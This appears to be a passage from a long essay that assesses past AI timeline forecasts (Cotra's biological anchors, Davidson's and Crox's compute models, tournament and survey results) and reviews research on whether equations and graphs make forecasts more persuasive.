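Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he changed his mind about how much they showed. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not an increase in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one published model, doubling that compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

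Tadepalli also doubted the reports of how much AI was speeding up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said it sped up their work by a factor of as much as 12. He calculated that even a factor of 7 would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculated that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress. He expects the true figure to be somewhat higher, but a figure near 1.1 would remove the main reason for the November revision.

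## 2025 and 2026: the compute forecasts set against events

In Cotra's spreadsheet, algorithms improve at a steady rate, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI systems take over part of the research as they improve, and the median date for full automation of cognitive work is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he took from Cotra's. By 2025 there were enough data to compare the growth rates in both models with actual growth.

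### Letting AI speed up AI

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of people's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that the 20% level would need 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and full automation would need 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible because different kinds of evidence gave different estimates. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. Comparing brain sizes gave an estimate of about two. In people, a brain 10% bigger goes with roughly five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger might add 120, though Davidson admitted that this was "extrapolating heroically".

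As AI takes over some of a field's tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. In the model, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies the work done each year by between 1 / (1 − x) and the cube of that. Automating a fifth of the tasks gives 1.25 to 2 times as much work, and automating half gives 2 to 8 times as much. The upper figures assume an almost unlimited supply of AI workers, who still have to wait for the people doing the remaining tasks. The extra research produces cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which make the next training run more effective, so the next AI can do more of the tasks. The model also assumes that investment rises sharply once AI can do about 6% of the economy's cognitive work.

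Under Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without help from AI and 5 with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, taking the compute requirement from Cotra's anchors. The simulations gave a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2029, 20% by late 2032, 50% by 2043 and 80% by 2070. He estimated that AI's help brings full automation forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. For a fixed compute requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help earlier.

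The model is still most sensitive to the compute requirement, which nobody can measure. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033. Other readers argued for later dates. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the report on LessWrong, gave five arguments for them and thought AI was still one or two major breakthroughs away from abstract reasoning.

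### Crox's check

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table adds Cotra's assumptions for comparison.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2025 to 2040 | Davidson, before AI helps much | Epoch AI's data, as Crox used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | slow | 1.35× to 1.6× |
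| Physical compute | 1.9× | about 1.9× | 4× to 5× |
| Algorithms | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.3× to 2.6× | about 2.5× | about 12× |

Physical compute grew faster than spending and hardware prices alone would explain, partly because companies lengthened their training runs. Neither Cotra nor Davidson had modelled this change.

Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten relies on Crox's work but gives different totals. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 years at the second. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020, AGI would arrive in about 2042 at the first rate and 2032 at the second.

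Crox's figure of 2.5-fold growth a year fits the old forecasts better than Alexander's 3.6-fold. At 2.5-fold, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives 2050, Cotra's actual median. Alexander's 3.6 may be a mistake, since Alexander uses the same number for the measured growth of physical compute alone. The disagreement over the measured rate hardly matters, because growth of 12-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold would bring the date forward by only about seven months.

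Cotra's compute forecast for 2025 was very good. Her figure of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest affordable training run is close to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and she made the forecast when the largest language model had used roughly a thousandth as much. She also expected growth in physical compute to slow sharply after 2025, and her rates for 2025 to 2040 look too low. Crox expected a gentler slowdown, because at the current pace the data centres for training and running a leading model would cost close to $1 trillion by about 2030.

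### A second correction

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own account shows that the date depends only partly on those numbers.

| Change to the interactive version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| A lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

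Crox then worked out scenarios by hand, assuming growth would slow, and got an average of about 2030. The conservative scenario gave 2035 and the aggressive one 2026.

The lower requirement came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox calculated that full automation needed 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10^36. The evidence for 2.5% included early METR tests and interviews with researchers, but Crox called the figure "hard to ground empirically" and considered this correction the more debatable of the two. If the true share were 0.25% or 15%, the date would shift substantially.

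This correction also means the calculation no longer relies on estimates about the brain. Cotra's requirement came from synapses and horizon lengths, whereas Crox's comes from an opinion about how much of a researcher's job a chatbot could do in 2024. That may well be a better starting point, but then the agreement with a date of 2030 does not support the biological anchors.

In Crox's central scenario, the leading companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold in 2025. It grew about 4.8-fold. For 2026, Crox expected mass layoffs directly attributed to AI in some industries, and AI that could automate at least a fifth of AI research. One reader wondered why such a careful update had drawn a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional scenario of an AI takeover within two years. Another replied that people find it hard to empathise with dry numbers.

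### The study of image classifiers

In Alexander's comparison, the largest error is in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months.

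Cotra knew of one other paper that tried to measure such progress systematically, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace. She did not examine it closely because most of it predated modern neural networks. Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to want to change her assumptions.

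A halving every 16 months means that algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient each year. Cotra's slower rates equal about 1.3 times a year, and Epoch AI measured 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, her decision to slow the rate down accounts for about a third of the error and the study accounts for the rest, so a forecast that used the best available data without adjustment would still have been much too slow. Alexander's explanation for the study's low rate is that matching a 2012 classifier had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had many.

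By 2023, Davidson had less excuse for assuming slow algorithmic progress. He wrote that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he kept a doubling time of 2.5 years because he expected progress towards AGI to be slower than progress on narrow tasks. He also said that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. A careful reader could therefore have seen that the number was doubtful and roughly how much it affected the forecast.

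The threefold figure is also an estimate, and less direct than a count of chips and training days. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes it as the yearly fall in the cost of developing a model from new training techniques and better data. Crox mentions critics who think the method overstates progress by counting gains that don't carry over to larger models. One of Crox's reviewers pointed to an error that would understate progress, since the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, beats older designs by more at large scale than at small scale.

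### Would one correction have been enough?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's structure was sound and that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". He thinks correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to the dates people now expect. The dates below test this on her central case, the medium horizon anchor, by keeping her forecasts of budgets and hardware prices and changing only the one for algorithmic progress.

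| Compute requirement halves every | With Cotra's ceiling on total gains | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, a typical value for Cotra | 2048 to 2049 | 2048 to 2049 |
| 16 months, as in the image classifier study | 2043 to 2044 | 2040 to 2041 |
| 7.6 months, or threefold a year | 2043 to 2044 | 2035 to 2036 |

Cotra's spreadsheet caps algorithmic improvement for this anchor at a thousandfold by 2100. At threefold a year, algorithms reach that cap in a little over six years, after which only hardware and spending can close the gap. Correcting the rate alone therefore moves the forecast about five years earlier. Removing the cap as well moves it another eight years earlier, but a forecast of 2030 would still require another change, such as faster growth in physical compute or a lower compute requirement.

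Algorithms account for only about half of the error in the growth of effective compute on Crox's figures, and about three quarters on Alexander's. "One parameter" fairly describes the biggest mistake, but it understates the size of the correction.

Alexander's claim that the choice of anchor hardly matters also depends on the growth rate. The medians of the short and long horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes that gap in less than seven years, compared with 27 years under Cotra's inputs. The horizon length looked decisive in 2020 because growth in her model was so slow.

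### Three explanations of one error

A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that the method had never been connected to reality, so no single input could be to blame. It focused on the evolution anchor, in which most of the computation is done by nematode worms. Alexander had said that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave the sensible one in the middle. The reply compared this to an economist whose growth forecast gives a 10% chance each to the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister given the forecast would doubt the rest of it.

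The medium horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date as the whole set of anchors, so the comparison doesn't show that this anchor was wrong.

The reply also argued that the recent acceleration came from models that use more computation on each answer, a change of the kind Yudkowsky had said would overtake Cotra's calculation. Alexander considers this change too small to explain an error of decades. Davidson had discussed the possibility in 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought letting AI think for longer might cut the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and adding this to his best-guess run moved the date about five years earlier. So the compute framework could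 represent this development, although Cotra's original spreadsheet had no input for it.

A commenter on the reply retold the story of a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks it with chalk, and bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter wrote that commissioning a long report with graphs is the $5 part, and that people should give its length no credit. The commenter was dismayed that the report could still seem more impressive than Yudkowsky's dialogue after the report had proved wrong and the dialogue right.

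But Yudkowsky had committed himself only to a direction, earlier than Cotra's median. A coin toss between "earlier" and "later" would be right half the time, so his being right at most doubles the odds that he knew something. The dialogue's arguments may deserve more credit than that, but readers have to judge them separately.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a third explanation in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her model left out the help that AI would give to research before becoming transformative, which Davidson later included. Her model did leave this out, but that can't explain why effective compute grew so much faster than expected up to 2025. If AI could do 2.5% of research tasks at the end of 2024, Davidson's formula implies that it had raised research output by only 3% to 8%.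 Shah's explanation fits late 2026 better, when METR judged that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### The best available argument

Shah called forecasting from compute "the worst form of timelines prediction" except for all the others that people had tried. He agreed that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". He worried most about the assumption, which rested on an eight-page document, that human designs lag behind natural ones by a similar factor in different fields.

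Another participant asked how much an argument should change anyone's mind if it is crazy but the best available. If AGI is coming in a certain year, there should be good arguments for that year. Crazy arguments exist for every year, so finding one is hardly evidence that AGI will arrive then. On this view, the clearest model may just be the most detailed version of an unlikely hypothesis.

Shah replied that someone who starts with almost no opinion can reasonably change their view a lot in response to a rough argument, as long as it has some connection with reality. He gave Cotra's framework a medium probability of being a good way to think about the subject, and expected many of its details to change.

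He also said the argument would have been stronger if researchers had stated exactly which performance measures the comparison between nature and engineering applies to, and had collected more examples. They could also have repeated the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap closes at the same rate in every field. All of this was possible in 2020, without waiting for AGI. If the gap had varied wildly between fields or decades, the brain would have been a poor guide to the compute requirement. Shah thought that the work would have been laborious, that few people could have done it, and that Davidson's project was a better use of their time.

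### Credit after the event

A model that fits the facts once somebody has corrected its inputs may have been useless beforehand. The corrected date of 2030 can't yet be checked against the facts, because no one knows when AGI will arrive. Alexander says it "matches the current vibes", so he is comparing it with other people's forecasts. Users of the same spreadsheet had already got medians ranging from 2030 to 2090. We would expect some set of inputs to produce the currently popular date whether or not the model's structure is any good, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

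Crox's first correction deserves more weight than his second because it left him little freedom to steer the result. He took the growth rates from measurements that Epoch AI had made for other purposes, left the compute requirement unchanged, and got late 2034. This is a real conditional forecast: if full automation needs 10^36 FLOP with older algorithms, and these trends continue, it arrives in the mid-2030s. The second correction left him much more freedom, and it moved the date further.

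Some of Cotra's claims were testable from the start. She forecast the compute of the largest training run five years ahead and came within about 25%. She also assumed that AI would keep improving smoothly as companies scaled up their existing methods, which Yudkowsky doubted at the time. People who expected those methods to stall gave that outcome a much lower probability, so she gained credibility relative to them. Her forecast of compute growth was accurate or too cautious, but none of this tests the claim that the threshold lies near the brain's computation, which is still a guess.

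In a thread under the retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader suggested that better data might not have changed Cotra's answer, because social pressure had more or less settled it in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date, without any dishonesty. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the details, because only one study of algorithmic progress had been available and the other inputs were roughly right.

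The reader pointed to the revision in which Cotra moved her median to 2040. She listed about five changes, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, and attributed them largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events. In 2020, reasonable versions of the model could therefore have given an earlier date. That is evidence that she had room to adjust the result, but not that she did so, and the reader admitted that the theory of social pressure is worryingly hard to disprove.

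### How other forecasters did

Most rival forecasters had expected less AI progress than Cotra. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%.

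The superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time for spending on the largest training run was also far too long, because on Epoch AI's figures spending doubled about every nine months. Their good record on elections and wars did not help them forecast a quantity that was already growing very fast.

People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

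| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
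| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The miss was partly due to an outdated starting figure for revenue. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and even if revenue had tripled, as the more optimistic respondents assumed, it would have reached only $19 billion.

Cotra came third out of the 421, so whatever went wrong in 2020, she was unusually good at forecasting AI a year ahead. Half the respondents expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the benchmarks about as well as the half who expected such machines later, with no statistically significant difference. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about how soon such machines will follow, so accuracy on benchmarks is barely any help in choosing between an early date and a late one.

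Todd scored forecasts over a longer period, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel he belonged to. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd blames his habit of placing forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. He also blames his habit of treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%.

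Company leaders were the most accurate, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. But people raising money for fast progress would probably predict it whether or not it was coming, so their accuracy is weaker evidence of good judgement than the same record would be for somebody with nothing to gain.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Each of those seven carries a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the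 same each year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas.

The forecasts about the economy held up best. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected most of it to carry on much as normal for a while, and by October 2026 he could see no large effect of AI on GDP or employment.

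## Who was persuaded by the numbers, and how far

We can't tell from a forecast's accuracy why people believed it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares how persuasive the same AI forecast is with and without its equations and graphs. Similar experiments on research abstracts, drug descriptions and wildlife statistics have had mixed results.

### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation could impress people. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation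 adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract. Participants then rated the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100.

The table shows how many points higher people rated the abstract with the equation. The 95% intervals follow from the averages and standard deviations Eriksson published.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain | 95% interval |
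|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson's summary lists medicine among the fields where the effect did not appear, but the 16 people from medicine are too few to show that it was absent. The interval for that group easily includes the 6.6 points found in the humanities and social sciences. The evidence for no effect is stronger in mathematics, science and technology, although a gain of up to about three points remains possible. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

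Eriksson's result counts against the simplest worry about AI forecasts, that equations unduly impress technically trained readers. But the equation in the experiment was nonsense, as anyone who tries to match its symbols to the text can find out, while the equations in AI forecasts make sense. A physicist who checks Cotra's formula for training compute will find the multiplication correct and may trust the answer more as a result, although a physics degree doesn't help in deciding whether a training example should last a second or a year. The experiment can't show whether correct algebra makes people trust doubtful inputs. It also measured opinions of the research's quality, and someone can admire a paper without believing its conclusion.

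### Graphs that persuade, inform or exaggerate

The best-known experiments on graphs come from Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, who published *Blinded with Science* in 2014. Participants read that an imaginary drug had cut the rate of the common cold from 87% to 47%. According to The New York Times, 68% of those who read only the text believed that the drug reduced illness. Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* reports that 97% of those who also saw a bar graph of the results believed it, all but one person. The difference is large, but only 61 people took part.

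The Journalist's Resource describes two further experiments, with 56 and 57 participants. In one, the group without a graph read the figures twice, to test whether the graph persuaded people only by repeating them. In the other, half the participants saw the drug's chemical formula. Both the graph and the formula made the claims more persuasive, and people who believed more strongly in science were more affected. If that finding were reliable, it would apply to many of the people who read AI forecasts.

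There are good reasons to doubt the study. Cornell later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data (Retraction Watch, *The Top 10 Retractions of 2018*). But Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed this study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results (*Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, 2018).

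Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to help people understand how well a drug worked, though probably only a little. If a graph changes someone's mind by helping them understand the data, they are responding to evidence, and critics of AI forecasts should not count that as a rhetorical effect.

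Research on brain images followed a similar course. An early study found that the images made scientific reasoning seem more convincing, but a large replication found little or no effect, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The effect of photographs has replicated better. People are more likely to accept a trivia claim about macadamia nuts if they see a picture of the nuts beside it, even though the picture doesn't show whether the claim is true.

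A graph can also exaggerate a trend. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed 247 American adults a line graph in which the population of an invented bird rose by less than 20%. Some saw a vertical axis that began at zero, and others saw one that began just below the data, which made the rise look much steeper. Some read that the bird was endangered, and others that it was an invasive pest.

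| Average estimate of the increase | Axis from zero | Shortened axis |
|---|---|---|
| Readers told the bird was a pest | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Readers told the bird was endangered | 17.3% | 28.4% |

Driessen and colleagues' own figures suggest that the shortened axis had a significant effect, although they concluded that it did not. Their main statistical model lets the effect of the axis vary with a person's graph literacy, scored from 0 to 4. The 5.68 percentage points they call non-significant is the effect for someone who scores zero. Each point of literacy adds 1.96 percentage points, so at the average score of 1.74 the effect is 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.74 = 9.1 percentage points. A simpler model without graph literacy also gives 9.1 percentage points, and that result is highly significant.

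They also concluded that the story matters more than the axis, because the story moved people's opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while the axis moved it by about 0.25. But it was sensible for people to change their opinion with the story, since more birds are good news if the species is endangered and bad news if it is a pest.

The Bluebeak result is relevant to the graph that accompanied AI 2027. The graph's curve rose more steeply than typical runs of the model behind it, so readers who relied on the graph probably expected faster progress than the model predicted.

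### What machine learning researchers liked

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested real texts about AI risk on a more relevant audience. They picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences, and 28 of these researchers rated eight introductory texts and talks on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

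The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next. An essay by Cotra came seventh and a talk by Carlsmith came last, although both were popular in effective altruism. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and the views of people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

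The two lowest-rated items were Cotra's essay on why it might be hard to make AI systems do what people want, and Carlsmith's talk, of which the researchers watched only the first 37 minutes. Neither was a forecasting model, so the survey can't show what the researchers would have thought of the Biological Anchors report.

The survey also didn't measure persuasion. It asked people how far they agreed with a text, which gives uncontroversial texts an advantage. One commenter on the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts say little about AI risk, so researchers could enjoy and agree with them without becoming more worried.

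Still, the comments suggest that METR's time horizons, which are measurements, would appeal to this audience more than Cotra's anchors. They may be judging the evidence soundly, or they may like work that resembles their own. To tell which, somebody would have to test whether a weak argument persuades them when it is written as a machine learning paper.

### Why an institution might want a number

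A foundation has reasons for wanting a forecast that an individual reader does not. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that organisations turn to calculation when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement, and he described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed elaborate rules for comparing the costs and benefits of dams and other water projects, largely because railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept challenging its choices. Experts whose authority is secure need rules less. British actuaries in the 1850s told Parliament that no formula could replace their judgement about the finances of insurance companies.

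Open Philanthropy was closer to the actuaries' position. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it did not have to justify itself to voters. It did not rely on a model when it announced in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, that AI would be a major priority.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more. He wrote that without the 10% view, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but a lower priority.

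Karnofsky based the 10% mainly on a large number of undocumented conversations. He had talked most with three friends who did AI research: Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. He admitted they were fairly junior and unrepresentative. He had also considered surveys of experts, but thought most of the answers were off the cuff. He thought estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do.

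So the best-documented number behind the foundation's decision had no equations or graphs to support it, and Karnofsky had largely set aside the comparison with the brain that Cotra would later develop. Cotra's report cannot have caused the foundation's priority, which came first, but the foundation could have used it to defend that priority, as Porter's theory suggests. The foundation had critics to worry about. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* passed on a rumour that academics had dismissed Yudkowsky's institute as cranks when the foundation consulted them, and that the foundation's staff feared for their credibility.

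But Cotra's report is a poor defence of that kind. The Corps's rules were useful because they appeared to leave no room for discretion, whereas Cotra repeatedly told readers which numbers she had chosen by judgement. Her median of 2050 also justified urgent spending less well than Karnofsky's earlier 10% estimate.

### Did the 30-year median control the money?

Yudkowsky thinks the report did serious harm. In December 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken beliefs about AI, that these beliefs "were in control of funding", and that the foundation had promoted them over saner ones. His main examples were Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's 5%. He recalled foundation staff telling him in person that both were representative, and that the foundation would use views like these to decide whether to fund his institute.

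He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines, or with estimates of ruin above 10%, had been able to direct substantial funds or publicity before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He said it would not be enough that the staff had discussed such views, or that the foundation had publicly conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared the foundation to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship, who announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week just as the passengers have begun to listen to somebody shouting about lifeboats. The expert's precise number and serious manner make the passengers feel safer than they should.

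Shah agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he did not think these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to prepare for cases where AI comes early and is dangerous, which are easier to influence. Another respondent cited Karnofsky's 2016 post and believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines under 30 years and risks above 10%, but acknowledged having evidence for only some of these claims.

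A foundation whose median forecast for transformative AI is 30 years away can still reasonably spend most of its money on early scenarios. Suppose one grant helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and another of the same size helps only if it doesn't. At the 15% probability of arrival by 2036 given in Cotra's report, the first grant is the better choice if it does more than about 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as much good as the second, each in the cases where it helps. At 50%, it only has to do more good than the second. A foundation that expects AI later will therefore find fewer early-scenario grants worthwhile than one that expects it sooner.

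Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had often asked what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, since many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. By December 2025 he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.

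Others disputed that people around the foundation shared Cotra's median. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that in 2017 he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI. The eight medians, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, sixteen years earlier than Cotra's date for transformative AI. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report forecast.

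If MacAskill is right, many insiders held a different number from the one with the most elaborate support. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 that may explain why. Advisers who worked closely with the foundation said they took short timelines seriously, but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. Nobody else has described the talk in public, but if such caution was common, the published forecasts would have been later than the private ones.

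The replies make it unlikely that the 30-year median determined which technical projects got money, but they show less about its influence on everyone else. Shah recalled that some communities deferred a great deal to the foundation's views, which he attributed more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money. He added that Yudkowsky's own followers deferred to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. Deferring to people with good judgement can be sensible, but someone who does so is responding to the authors, and might have accepted the same date from them in a one-page note.

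Shah also remembered asking an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion when the foundation was funding the research centre where he worked. The employee refused to answer because the foundation did not want the people it funded to adopt its beliefs. This suggests that the foundation saw the danger, though researchers who wanted grants could still read the published reports.

### Surer than the people who made the number

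For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist of science Donald MacKenzie interviewed people who had worked on the missiles and people who had argued about them. Those who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them. People who were committed to the missiles but had not done the measuring were the most confident in the figures. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme or preferred a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had the greatest doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle. His graph was a rough sketch, not based on measurements.

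The reception of the Biological Anchors report partly fits this pattern. Cotra, who made the estimate, said some of its inputs were likely to be knowably mistaken. If Yudkowsky remembers the conversation correctly, staff told him that the estimate represented the foundation's view, and they apparently treated it as settled enough to guide grants. Yudkowsky rejected the method and thought the estimate worthless.

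People further from the work also lost track of what the number meant. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the 2025 discussion that Cotra had forecast when economic growth would rise tenfold, an extreme standard, whereas Yudkowsky's post treats her median as a date for AGI. Barnett's own median for that rise in growth was around 2045, so he did not think events had proved her wrong.

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo are both counterexamples. Karnofsky ran the foundation, used Cotra's report and defended it, yet he could sympathise with any probability from 25% to 75% for 2060. Kokotajlo was enthusiastic about the report's framework but rejected its answer. He called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and when people who had read it asked for his own view, he explained why he thought its compute requirement was too high.

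The people who produce a forecast can also be too sure of it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some scientists who used climate models' results saw the models' faults more clearly than the modellers did. The same could happen with AI forecasts, because the people who build them often already hold strong opinions about AI. An outsider, titotal, found faults in AI 2027's code that its makers had missed.

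Many more people saw that scenario's title than its technical supplements. Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that calling it "AI 2027" sacrificed future credibility for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team had used a survey to help choose the name. His first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", but colleagues had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. Looking back, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

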